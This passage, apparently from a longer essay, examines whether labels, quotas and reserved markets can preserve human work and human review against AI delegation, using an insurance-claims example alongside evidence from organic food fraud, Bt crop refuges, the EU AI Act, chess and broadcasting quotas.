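A government that wants people to review its claims can require this in a contract and send auditors to check, but a household buying insurance can't. The household might prefer an insurer whose staff read the claims, but any insurer can advertise "personal attention", and the household can't find out which ones provide it. A trustworthy label would let customers who care about human review find the firms that offer it and pay them for it.

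### Why buyers who want human work may not pay for it

George Akerlof explained the difficulty in a 1970 article, *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars. A seller knows whether a car is good or a lemon (a bad one), but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that too low and keep them, which makes the average car on sale worse. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw. Trade in good cars can stop, even if some buyers would have paid what the owners wanted for a car they knew was good.

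The same could happen in claims handling. Suppose every customer values a reviewed claim at $9.50 and an unreviewed one at $8.50, while handling them costs $9 and $8, as before. If customers can't tell the two apart, the price depends on the share of all claims that insurers review. When that share is 90%, the price is $9.40, so reviewing insurers earn 40 cents a claim and delegating ones earn $1.40. The delegating insurers grow faster, which lowers the price. After about 24 years, half of all claims go unreviewed and the price has fallen to $9. From then on, reviewing insurers lose money on every claim. They close, although every customer would have paid $9.50 for a claim they knew was reviewed.

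A customer whose insurer paid the right amount for a flooded kitchen never learns whether a person read the claim. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called this a "credence" quality in 1973, meaning one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Firms that lie about such qualities lose little repeat business, whereas drivers in Akerlof's used-car market eventually learn whether they bought a lemon, so dealers who care about their reputation can benefit.

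AI also changes the mix of goods on sale. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026 from two years earlier, while the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell. ProMarket (2026) points out that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams, so flooding a platform can pay even if hardly anyone likes the results. As more AI-made work goes on sale, an unlabelled song or book is less likely to be human work, and a careful buyer will spend less on it.

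Amazon's shop pages don't label AI-written books, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies how reviewers voice suspicions that a book was written by AI. Readers can therefore suspect any book, including those written by people. Earlier research cited in the paper found that readers penalise AI-written content when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human work.

### How much of the market a label could hold

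Suppose a reliable label exists, and 20% of customers will pay $1 more for a reviewed claim. That averages 20 cents a claim across the whole market. An insurer that reviews claims and serves a cross-section of customers would earn $1.20 a claim and grow 12% a year, while rivals that delegate to AI grow 20%.

An insurer that serves only the customers willing to pay extra for review does much better. It charges them $11, spends $9 and earns $2, the same as a delegating insurer, but these customers make up only a fifth of the market. If the label is introduced at the start of the example, when reviewing insurers have 90% of the market, they still lose ground because most of their customers don't pay extra. Delegating insurers reach half the market after about 36 years instead of 25. Their share then keeps rising until it levels off at 80%, because the remaining customers all pay for review.

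In general, a label can protect a share of the market as large as the share of customers who will pay the full extra cost. If a fifth of customers will, the label works like a government reserving a fifth of demand, but without a vote to fund it. Customers also have to cover certification, so if it adds 10 cents a claim, they have to pay $1.10 rather than $1.

American organic food shows how much of a market a mature label can win. It has had a single legal standard since 2002 and accounts for about 6% of American food sales. Many shoppers also believe that it benefits their own health, an advantage that human review of insurance claims doesn't offer. If human review did equally well, insurers that delegate review to AI would handle about 94% of claims.

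The extra cost can also be too small to notice. If a household makes one claim in ten years, an extra $1 per claim adds 10 cents a year to its policy. Almost anyone could afford that, but a customer choosing between policies that differ by $50 has little reason to look for a label that reflects a 10-cent difference.

### What people say and what they pay

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated identical paintings, music and news headlines lower when they believed a machine had made them. It lists the usual explanations, which are that people value effort, a real connection to a maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

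Experiments with real money mostly find a smaller effect, or none. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that it came from ChatGPT, while the other half believed Brown had written it. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. A random draw set the price, so participants had no reason to misstate what the ending was worth to them.

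Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest gaps for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered almost the same amount for the ending as other readers did, a difference of 0.2 cents, or about 1%. The experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect on offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations.

When Abel and Johnson asked afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing. Even this group offered no less for the AI story than for the supposedly human one. Participants made their offers in private, halfway through a story, so the result may not apply to someone choosing a book in a shop or giving one as a present.

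In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone made other games. Participants stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In a later study, games by professionals in creative jobs did better than those by amateurs, but still worse than the AI's.

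Some buyers learned who had designed each game and others didn't. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents without this information and 6.0 cents with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

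The coding agent wrote all the games, so the experiment compared a person directing an AI with an AI working alone. It is therefore a weak test of demand for handmade things, but it comes fairly close to comparing reviewed with unreviewed work. The result is discouraging for human review, though buyers have less at stake in a one-minute game than in a refused insurance claim.

*No Silver Lining* (Lane, Pickard and Walker, 2025) similarly found that buyers were indifferent between human and AI production in laboratory auctions of images. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026), a smaller experiment with 254 people, found that labels didn't systematically change even the average ratings of very short stories, although readers assumed that the supposedly human ones had taken far longer to write.

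Some evidence is more favourable to labels. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which art labelled as human gained value when people saw it next to art labelled as AI-made, which suggests that human labels work better when the alternatives are labelled too. The economist Alex Imas argues that people value some things because others want them and can't have them. According to the summary *What Will Be Scarce?*, he and a co-author found in an art experiment that AI involvement removed this premium. This kind of scarcity may support the price of a painting, but people seem unlikely to want a human-reviewed insurance claim because others can't get one.

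For services, the results conflict. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. In a later experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, on about 70,000 job applications, 78% of applicants given a choice between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI. Attitudes may have changed between the two studies, and job applicants don't want the same things as people answering sales calls.

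None of these experiments tested whether customers pay for a person to check an AI's decision. The closest evidence on an ethical label in real shops may be a 2015 study of coffee by Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira. In 26 American supermarkets, a Fair Trade label raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10% when prices stayed the same. When the shops also raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase. In the insurance example, human review adds 10% to the price. Customers who already pay for good service might accept that, but those who buy the cheapest policy probably wouldn't.

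### How existing schemes check the claim

By March 2026 at least eight initiatives were competing to establish a human-made label, according to a BBC News count repeated in *Mají dość AI*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Several want to become as familiar as the Fair Trade mark. They differ greatly in how they check whether something is human-made.

Anyone can download a "human-made" icon from sites such as notbyai.fyi with little scrutiny, for free or for a fee, according to The News International's *Global push grows for 'Human-Made' labels as AI use expand*. Producers can also declare their work human-made themselves. The 2024 film *Heretic* ends with a credit stating that its makers used no generative AI, the distributor The Mise en scène Company put "No AI was used" on a film poster, and the British publisher Faber and Faber stamps some of its books "Human Written". The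 American radio company iHeartMedia began promoting itself as "guaranteed human" in late 2025, promising no AI presenters.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, relies on a contract with authors to support its "Human Authored" mark. The mark began in January 2025 as a trial for members and opened in March 2026 to all authors of books published in the United States. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors prove their identity, sign an agreement that the text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and receive a registration number that readers can look up. Non-members pay $10 a title. The Guild does not read the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text. It says it will act against false claims as breaches of contract and trademark infringement.

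The Guild rejects the complaint that its labelling scheme is an honour system. It points out that publishers also rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original, and don't check before they sign the contract. The comparison is fair, but a publisher that discovers plagiarism has lost money and has a reason to sue, whereas a reader who bought a falsely marked novel has lost a few dollars at most and will probably never know.

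The certification company AI CERTs put the total at about 5,000 titles by March 2026. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports in *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) that the Society of Authors runs a similar scheme in Britain and that the Writers' Union of Canada opened the mark to its almost 3,000 members in November.

Other schemes inspect the work. Proudly Human, an Australian company, audits every stage of a book's publication, and its chief executive, Alan Finkel, says that self-certification is not enough. Another, aifreecert, charges for checks by analysts who also use detection software. VerifiedHuman publishes separate standards for writers, visual artists, musicians, voice actors and organisations. *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), a guest article on the music trade site Hypebot, argued that labels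 would remain little more than marketing until the industry had a neutral standard and distributors enforced disclosure. A month later, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) proposed independent certification.

| How the scheme checks | What it can catch | A cheap way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Almost nothing | Download the icon |
| Signed contract and identity check | Producers whom somebody reports | Sign falsely and rewrite the obvious passages |
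| Detection software | Unedited AI output | Edit or paraphrase the output |
| Records of the making, such as drafts | Producers who kept no records | Have the AI produce the drafts as well |
| Audit with visits and interviews | Work without workers | Employ a few real ones for show |

Stricter checks cost more, and the added cost is a heavier burden for small producers. If an audit costs $5,000 a year, an insurer with 1,000 claims a year pays $5 per claim, far more than the review itself costs, while one with 100,000 claims pays 5 cents. A novelist who sells 500 copies could not afford the audit, which is a good reason for the Guild to use contracts instead.

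### How well people and software detect AI work

Without labels, ordinary buyers can do little better than guess which goods humans made. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, buyers without labels put the chance that a game was human-designed at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger version of the auctions by Lane and his colleagues, reports an earlier test in which people's estimates of whether images were AI-made were off by about 44 percentage points on average. Answering "50%" every time would have put them off by 50. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed a blind test with AI-generated and human music.

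Practice helps people recognise AI-written text. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer showed 300 articles to people who often use chatbots for writing. The majority verdict of the best five was wrong on only one article. Most book buyers lack that experience and wouldn't pool their judgments with others before buying.

Software for detecting AI-made work has improved since OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 for poor accuracy. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared commercial detectors in 2025 and found that one, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than about one human text in 200 while catching nearly all the AI ones. Deezer says its software can recognise songs from the main music generators, and it has labelled them for listeners since 2025. These results mostly concern work that is entirely human or entirely AI-made. AI text that a person has reworked is harder to detect,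 and a detector that works on this year's models may miss output from next year's.

Because most applicants to a certification scheme are honest, many of the authors flagged by even a good detector can be innocent. Suppose authors register 5,000 books, of which 100 are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 guilty authors and 49 innocent ones. The Guild could use the results to choose which authors to ask for drafts, but could hardly revoke a mark on that evidence alone.

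### Labelling the AI instead

Many people, including the Authors Guild, think the duty to label should fall on producers of AI-generated content rather than on human producers. The Guild has campaigned for compulsory AI labels since 2023 and describes its own mark for human-written work as something for authors to use in the meantime. Compulsory AI labels cost human producers nothing and require no audit of their work.

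The European Union has gone furthest. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems left it largely unchanged. According to *AI Act update*, a summary by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before August, suppliers have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

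Firms that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, have to disclose that the content is AI-generated. Another law firm, Cobalt, adds that producers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation, and that the Commission has issued guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

According to Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, the duty to disclose AI-generated text doesn't apply to AI-assisted content that a human has reviewed before publication. This exemption makes human review more attractive to publishers, since a reviewed article can appear without a label that might put readers off. It also gives publishers a reason to have editors approve articles without reading them.

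Compulsory labels for AI work, unlike voluntary labels for human work, must be applied by firms that lose by doing so. Once most honest firms comply, buyers take a missing label as a sign of human work, which rewards firms that cheat. Suppose insurers handle 1,000 claims, have people review half of them, and label 60% of the unreviewed ones. That leaves 500 reviewed and 200 unreviewed claims without a label. A customer who would pay $1 extra for review should then pay only about 71 cents extra for an unlabelled claim, so insurers lose 29 cents on each claim they review and gain 71 cents on each unreviewed claim they fail to label. Enforcement is also harder, because the authority has to search everything that lacks a label, whereas a voluntary scheme only has to check the firms that apply for its mark.

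Copyright gives producers another reason to hide AI's role, according to *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* in the Virginia Law Review, because American law doesn't protect material that AI generated on its own.

It is also uncertain how much the labels change what people buy. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a photograph or a matching AI image, which sometimes carried a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and few people could recall where the picture had come from. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative British sample and found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Labels may also influence readers less as AI output becomes normal, since a label on nine articles in ten would no longer help them choose.

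### When a false label pays

Firms can profit by using a label falsely. In the insurance example, an honest insurer with the label and an open delegator without it each earn $2 a claim. A delegator that uses the label falsely, and pays a clerk 10 cents to sign the files, charges $11, spends $8.10 and earns $2.90. It grows 29% a year. If firms like this start with a tenth of the labelled business, they hold half of it after about 30 years. To prevent that, the expected penalty has to exceed 90 cents a claim, which is the extra $1 the label brings in less the 10 cents spent on faking it.

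The same reasoning applies to books, though the sums are smaller. If the mark would earn the seller of an AI-written novel an extra $150, and the Guild identifies one false claim in a hundred, damages have to exceed $15,000 to make lying unprofitable. The Guild also limits how many new titles an author can register in a year. This cap may be its best defence, because people who sell AI-written books make money from volume, so the cap removes most of the profit from lying even if nobody detects the lie.

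Organic farming has more experience with false labelling than any human-made label has. From 2010 to 2017 Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, led a scheme that sold more than $142 million worth of grain, most of it falsely labelled as organic. He had some certified fields and used their certificates to pass off ordinary grain from elsewhere. Much of the grain became feed for animals whose meat was also sold as organic, and people eating the meat could not taste the difference. In 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

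Organic corn often costs about twice as much as ordinary corn. If that held for everything Constant sold, buyers paid roughly $70 million of the total, or about $10 million a year, for a quality the grain lacked. Honest organic farmers had to compete with him on price, even though inspections, paperwork and legal limits on the word "organic" were meant to protect them. The threat of a severe sentence can't have deterred him much, presumably because he thought he was unlikely to be caught.

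Inspectors can detect some false organic labels by comparing a farm's sales with what its certified acreage could have grown. The United States tightened its organic rules in 2024 and now requires inspectors to make these comparisons. Similar checks would work for human review. An insurer that says a person spends two minutes on each of 100,000 claims needs 3,333 hours of work, or about two full-time reviewers. If its payroll shows only one, the label is false. Two reviewers might still sign without reading, so these checks catch only the crudest fraud, and planted errors would still be needed to find the rest.

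#### Competing labels

With eight labels available, a firm can also legally choose the easiest one. Suppose a strict label requires a person to read every claim, at $1 each, and a lax one requires a person to read only one in ten, at an average of 10 cents a claim. If customers can't remember which is which, both labels earn the same premium, and firms with the lax one keep 90 cents more per claim. The labels then become a market for lemons, in which lax labels drive out strict ones. Organic food had a similar mix of private and state standards until a national standard replaced them, and Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, argues that human-made labels need a universal definition too.

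#### How much AI help to allow

A universal definition of "human-made" is hard to write because most software now contains some AI. Rzeczpospolita describes a debate over three levels: purely human work, AI-assisted work and AI-generated work. The term "human-washing" already exists for claims that blur these levels.

In June 2026 the Guild's certification page listed brainstorming, spelling, grammar and research among the minimal uses of AI that it allowed. By August the list no longer included brainstorming. In its answers to authors, the Guild still accepts brainstorming and outlining "at a very high level", but not help with developing characters or plot. Authors may use AI to correct errors in their text but not to rewrite whole sentences. The Guild disregards AI-made titles and indexes, but forbids putting the mark on an AI-generated cover.

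Authors have reason to bend such rules. In experiments described in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people placed a lower value on art labelled as involving AI, even when the AI had only helped a human artist. An author who admits using a chatbot to untangle one chapter therefore loses much of the premium for human-made work, but can keep it by staying quiet. Austrian publishers called a general AI-free sticker unworkable, according to Entangled Text, and instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI to the publisher.

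The word "reviewed" would cause the same trouble on an insurance label. It might mean that a person reads every claim, every refusal, or only the claims that the software flags as doubtful. It might also mean only that a person is available if the customer complains, which is presumably the meaning insurers would prefer.

### Delegation that customers never see

Labels are easiest to apply to a finished thing, such as a novel. The Human Authored mark covers only the text. A book can accurately carry the mark even if the publisher used AI to pick the manuscript from a thousand submissions, set the print run and decide which editors to dismiss. Much of the delegation that matters for how institutions work may involve decisions like these.

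Detection software can't show whether a person reviewed an insurance decision, because reviewed and unreviewed decisions can contain exactly the same words. Article 50 doesn't cover such decisions either. A claimant who chats with an insurer's AI system must be told that it is AI, but the disclosure rule for text applies only to text published on matters of public interest. A refusal letter drafted by AI falls outside that rule, so its only mark may be machine-readable.

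A scheme could certify whole firms instead of products, and VerifiedHuman's standard for organisations is a step in that direction. An auditor could ask who approves prices, dismissals and investments, and check the minutes. But these are the decisions managers most want to keep private. They are also fewer and more varied than claims, so an auditor could not test them by planting errors or counting hours. Nor could an auditor tell from the minutes whether an executive thought about each of an AI system's recommendations before agreeing or simply adopted them all.

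Customers would also have less reason to pay. Someone with a flooded kitchen gains nothing directly if a person rather than an AI system sets the insurer's advertising budget, even if they would rather live in a society where people make such decisions. For them, human decision-making of this kind is purely a public good, so too few would pay for it.

Most of what firms buy from each other never reaches a household under its own name. An insurer may hire one company to handle claims and another to check for fraud, and neither sells to customers who look for labels. Organic rules address this by requiring certified feed for organic chickens, so the shopper's premium pays the grain farmer as well. A label for human review could similarly require an insurer to use only suppliers that also use human review. But each additional supplier covered would raise the price of the labelled policy and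 give somebody like Constant another chance to mix in work that doesn't qualify.

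## Markets and roles reserved for humans

A government can close part of a market to firms that delegate to AI, whereas a label leaves them free to sell to anyone who doesn't look for it. For example, a government might require a person to settle every claim on a home that a flood or fire has made uninhabitable. Contest organisers and magazine editors can set similar rules for entrants and contributors. Inside these protected niches, organisations that rely on people compete only with one another, so they don't have to match the costs of delegating firms. Labels and reserved contracts create niches too, but those last only while buyers keep paying extra.

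The rest of the economy stays open to delegation, which fits Bostrom's view that not every niche has to favour the types he values. He aims to maximise the resources those types hold, or at least to keep those resources from falling to zero. A reserved niche clearly helps with the second aim.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom writes that a type can be outcompeted by dying out or by surviving as a shrinking fraction of the whole. He regards even the second as a disaster, because the efficient type would use up resources that the other could have put to more meaningful purposes.

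A niche can prevent extinction, but whether it also keeps the share steady depends on how the rule sets the niche's size. Suppose the law reserves 200 claims a year for human review in a market of 1,000, and delegating insurers win all the rest. If the market grows 5% a year, the reserved share falls from 20% to 7.5% after twenty years and 4.6% after thirty, even though delegators take none of the reserved claims. A law that reserved a fifth of all claims would keep the share at 20%.

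The rule may also protect the work without protecting the firms that specialise in it. An insurer that delegates all its other claims to AI could open a small department of human reviewers and compete for the reserved ones. It earns $2 on each unreserved claim, so it can afford to charge $9 for reserved claims and make no profit on them. A rival that handles only reserved claims also makes no profit at $9, and has no other income. People would still review the reserved claims, but eventually only in departments of firms that delegate everything else.

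### Refuges for insects

Deliberately protected niches have been well studied in farming. Since the mid-1990s farmers have grown cotton and corn with genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plants poisonous to certain caterpillars and beetles. A few insects carry mutations that let them survive the poison, and in a region that grew only Bt crops, these insects would be almost the only ones left to breed. Regulators in several countries therefore require farmers to plant some land with ordinary varieties, as refuges where insects without the mutations survive.

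Refuges work best when resistance is recessive, meaning an insect survives on the crop only if it inherits the mutation from both parents. Suppose one copy of the gene in a thousand has the mutation, so one insect in a million has two mutated copies. A million larvae hatch in the Bt field, and 250,000 in a refuge that takes up a fifth of the land. One resistant moth emerges from the Bt field, and 250,000 moths emerge from the refuge. The resistant moth almost certainly mates with a susceptible one, and the crop kills their offspring, which have only one mutated copy.

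The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* gives the required refuge sizes. For corn that makes a single toxin against caterpillars, the refuge is 20% in the Corn Belt and 50% in cotton-growing regions, where the same pest is exposed to Bt toxins in both crops. For corn with two or more toxins against the same pest, the figures fall to 5% and 20%. Caterpillar refuges must lie within half a mile of the Bt field so that moths from the two can meet. The agency considers the strategy largely successful in delaying resistance but warns that preventing it entirely may not be possible.

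Some of the best evidence comes from northern China, where the cotton bollworm feeds on many crops and cotton is the only one with Bt genes. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, tracked a mutation that makes the insect resistant even when it inherits only one copy. The mutation's frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. They expected it to keep rising quickly, but in 2020 it was still 10%. Over the same period farmers planted much less cotton, which raised the average share of the bollworm's habitat acting as a refuge from 66% to 85%.

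A simulation that counted all the non-Bt crops as refuges predicted a frequency of 13% in 2020. With no refuge effect, the predicted frequency passed 75% within a year. Changes in insecticide spraying didn't fit the pattern either. The study covers only one region and one change of course, so it can't exclude every other cause, but the match is close. The study also suggests that once the unwanted type is common and resistance is no longer recessive, a refuge may have to take up most of the landscape.

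#### Where farmers did not plant them

A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of this year's crop, while every farmer in the area benefits years later. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) compares how four countries dealt with this. India made refuges compulsory for its Bt cotton, but more than seven million farmers grew it, nobody audited them and most planted no refuge. Researchers saw resistance in the pink bollworm in 2009, seven years after the cotton's official launch. Refuges were voluntary in Brazil, and perhaps only a fifth of growers planted them. The fall armyworm became resistant there and caused severe losses.

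In Australia, growers signed contracts, the seed company audited their refuges, and the growers' own association helped to run the scheme. During the eight years when farmers grew single-toxin cotton, at least 70% of their cotton had to be an ordinary variety, and resistance stayed rare. Insecticides had already failed these farmers once, which probably made them more willing to accept the rules. They also switched completely to two-toxin cotton in 2004, so later results can't be attributed to refuges alone.

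The American system fell in between. Industry surveys found that between 11% and 46% of corn growers skipped their required block refuges from 2011 to 2016 (Unglesbee 2020, *How to Save Bt*). Companies that sell Bt seed must police their own customers. A grower who skips the refuge two years running can lose access to that company's Bt products for a season but, as Carrière and colleagues point out, can still buy from a competitor.

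Companies now also sell bags with 5% or 10% ordinary seed mixed in, so that growers can't leave the refuge out. But the ordinary plants receive pollen from the Bt plants beside them, so insects feeding on the ordinary ears still eat some of the toxin. Texas A&M's *Refuge Requirements for Texas Bt Corn Targeted at Caterpillar Pests* (2025) rates such mixtures as inferior to separate blocks for delaying resistance in insects that feed on the ears. An insurer might have the same problem if each employee handled a few claims a day without the software. This would be easy to enforce, but employees who see the software's answers on all their other claims may gradually stop forming their own.

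Chinese farmers enlarged their refuges when they gave up cotton because labour had become expensive and the price had fallen, not because they wanted to manage resistance. In another case that Carrière and colleagues describe, growers in China saved money by using second-generation seed, a quarter of which grew into plants without the toxin, and resistance in the pink bollworm declined. Farmers maintained refuges best where planting them was profitable or where somebody checked that they did.

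A niche for human review would preserve the practice inside its borders but do little to spread it, because when reviewers leave a protected insurer for a delegating one, their new employer can tell them not to check. A refuge of ordinary corn, by contrast, affects the population around it, because susceptible moths fly out and dilute resistance elsewhere.

### Niches that prepare a technology for competition

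Innovation researchers developed the idea of a protected niche for a different purpose, to help new technologies mature. René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma set out this approach, called strategic niche management, in 1998. *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport* (Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues, 2002) describes it as managing the creation, development and breakdown of niches so that an industry's dominant technology can change. The book covers projects such as a trial of electric vehicles on the German island of Rügen and car-sharing in Switzerland. Designers can't foresee every problem in the laboratory, so people have to use a technology before it is good enough to sell widely, and somebody has to protect it in the meantime.

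They list four ways a niche can turn out. It can continue as a series of experiments. It can become a small market in which users see the advantages for themselves and suppliers invest. That market can expand and branch into others. The niche can also die out, though people may still have learned something useful from it.

In a fuller account of protection from 2012, Adrian Smith and Rob Raven wrote that a niche shields a technology from ordinary market pressures, nurtures it while people learn and build networks, and finally empowers it to leave. Empowerment can mean improving the technology until it competes under the existing rules ("fit and conform") or changing the rules until they suit it ("stretch and transform").

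South Korea required cinemas to show domestic films on 146 days a year, and in 2006 halved the quota to 73 days before trade talks with the United States. The domestic share of admissions fell from about 64% in 2006 to 42% in 2008, but by 2011 it was back above half. Korean studios had learned to make films that audiences chose to see, although the remaining quota may have helped.

Human review probably can't grow out of its niche by getting cheaper, as batteries did. Batteries get cheaper as factories make more of them, but a reviewer who has checked a million claims still needs about two minutes for the next one. Better tools could shorten this, but if they halved the time, review would still cost 50 cents more than no review, and the same tools might improve the unreviewed system too. Review could spread beyond its niche only if the rules outside changed. For instance, evidence of wrong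 refusals gathered in the niche might persuade a parliament to tax unreviewed claims, and the tax would make review competitive.

Reserving a market for human review makes its protection permanent, whereas niche managers rely on eventually withdrawing protection as a safeguard. Boon and Bakker (2016), in *Learning to shield*, note that ending protection too early can kill a technology, while ending it too late can produce "lazy" firms that have stopped improving. In both of their cases, urgently needed medicines and electric cars, governments had always meant the support to be temporary, but it was politically difficult to reduce. An insurer with a guaranteed market for reviewed claims would have little reason to review them well.

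The Dutch electric-car scheme also shows how easily a niche can fill with products that qualify for it but don't fully serve its purpose. The government included plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery. Drivers bought far more of them than expected, and the government then had to look for ways to persuade owners to charge their cars instead of driving on petrol.

### Chess, prizes and magazines

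Human-only chess has survived even though computers play better than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone now plays better than any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Players and spectators want a contest between people, so a stronger program is no substitute. By contrast, a family making an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen mainly wants the right payment, so an AI could be a substitute for a human claims handler.

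Even so, organisers of human chess have to work hard to keep computers out. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in the toilet, and the international federation banned him for six years. Online, Chess.com looks for cheats partly by comparing a player's moves with those a strong program would choose. It estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. The estimate may miss careful cheats, since a strong player may need help with only one or two moves in a game, which leaves little statistical trace. Tournament organisers can at least search the players and watch the board, which is closer supervision than an insurance reviewer gets.

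*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that bans AI-written stories, stopped accepting submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving about 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. The editor, Neil Clarke, found most of the AI stories easy to recognise, but recognising them took time, and writing them took almost none. Keeping a niche closed to AI therefore takes more work as attempts to enter it become easier.

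Prizes tend to have looser rules. Since 2023 only human creators have been eligible for a Grammy, the main American music award, but a recording that contains AI-generated material can still compete if the human contribution is meaningful. Judges then have to decide how much human contribution is enough, without having seen the work being made.

### Judges, jurors and licensed professions

The law reserves some roles for people. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". The American Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases and many civil ones. These may be the most secure niches, since a competitor can't enter them by being cheaper.

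Roles reserved for humans can still shrink. In *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), the legal scholar Marc Galanter counted trials in American federal courts. In 1962 about 5,800 civil cases ended during or after a trial, which was 11.5% of the cases the courts disposed of. By 2002 the number had fallen to about 4,600, or 1.8%, although the right to a jury had not changed. Most cases now end in a settlement or an early ruling by a judge, and many disputes never reach court because a contract sends them to private arbitration. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a person reviewing its decisions.

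People in roles reserved for humans, or their staff, can also delegate the work to AI. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools in drafting them. Lawyers in the cases noticed because the rulings cited false information. They would not have noticed a competent AI draft that a judge signed after a quick look.

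Occupational licensing can reserve a large share of jobs for humans. In the 1950s about one American worker in twenty needed a state licence to do their job, and by 2008 more than one in four did. But a licence mostly determines who is responsible for the work, not how much of it that person does. A hospital can have radiologists sign reports drafted by software, and then need fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. Lawmakers can also change which tasks are reserved. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which, after an initial period of checks, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

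### Quotas for local culture

Broadcasting quotas reserve a share of the market, so they can keep that share from shrinking as well as prevent extinction. Since 1996, French radio stations that play popular music have generally had to devote at least 40% of that music to French-language songs. Stations complied by playing a few hits repeatedly. In response, a 2016 law provided that if a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the excess doesn't count towards the quota.

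An older example is a 1927 British law that obliged distributors and cinemas to handle a minimum share of British films. American distributors met the quota by paying for cheap ones, and some cinemas reportedly showed these "quota quickies" in the morning to the cleaners. The quota kept studios open and technicians in work, but it rewarded firms for making films whether or not anyone watched them. Under a similar quota for human review, insurers would fill the reserved share with the claims that take the least time to read.

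The protected group is hard to define even when everyone is honest. In 1991 Canada's broadcasting regulator decided that songs on an album by Bryan Adams, a Canadian, did not count as Canadian because he had written them with a foreign producer. It later changed the rule. The same question about joint work arises when a person settles a claim with the help of software, and it would come up millions of times a year.

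A 40% quota for French songs is politically possible partly because a French song costs a station about as much to play as an English one, apart from any listeners the station loses. In the insurance example, review adds 10% to the price, so a 40% quota would cost customers much more.

### How large a niche has to be

People who want a niche for human review may want it for three different purposes, and each calls for a different size.

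One reason to reserve markets and roles for humans is to keep skills and working organisations alive in case AI systems fail. Skills can fade quickly. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that doctors need regular practice without the software.

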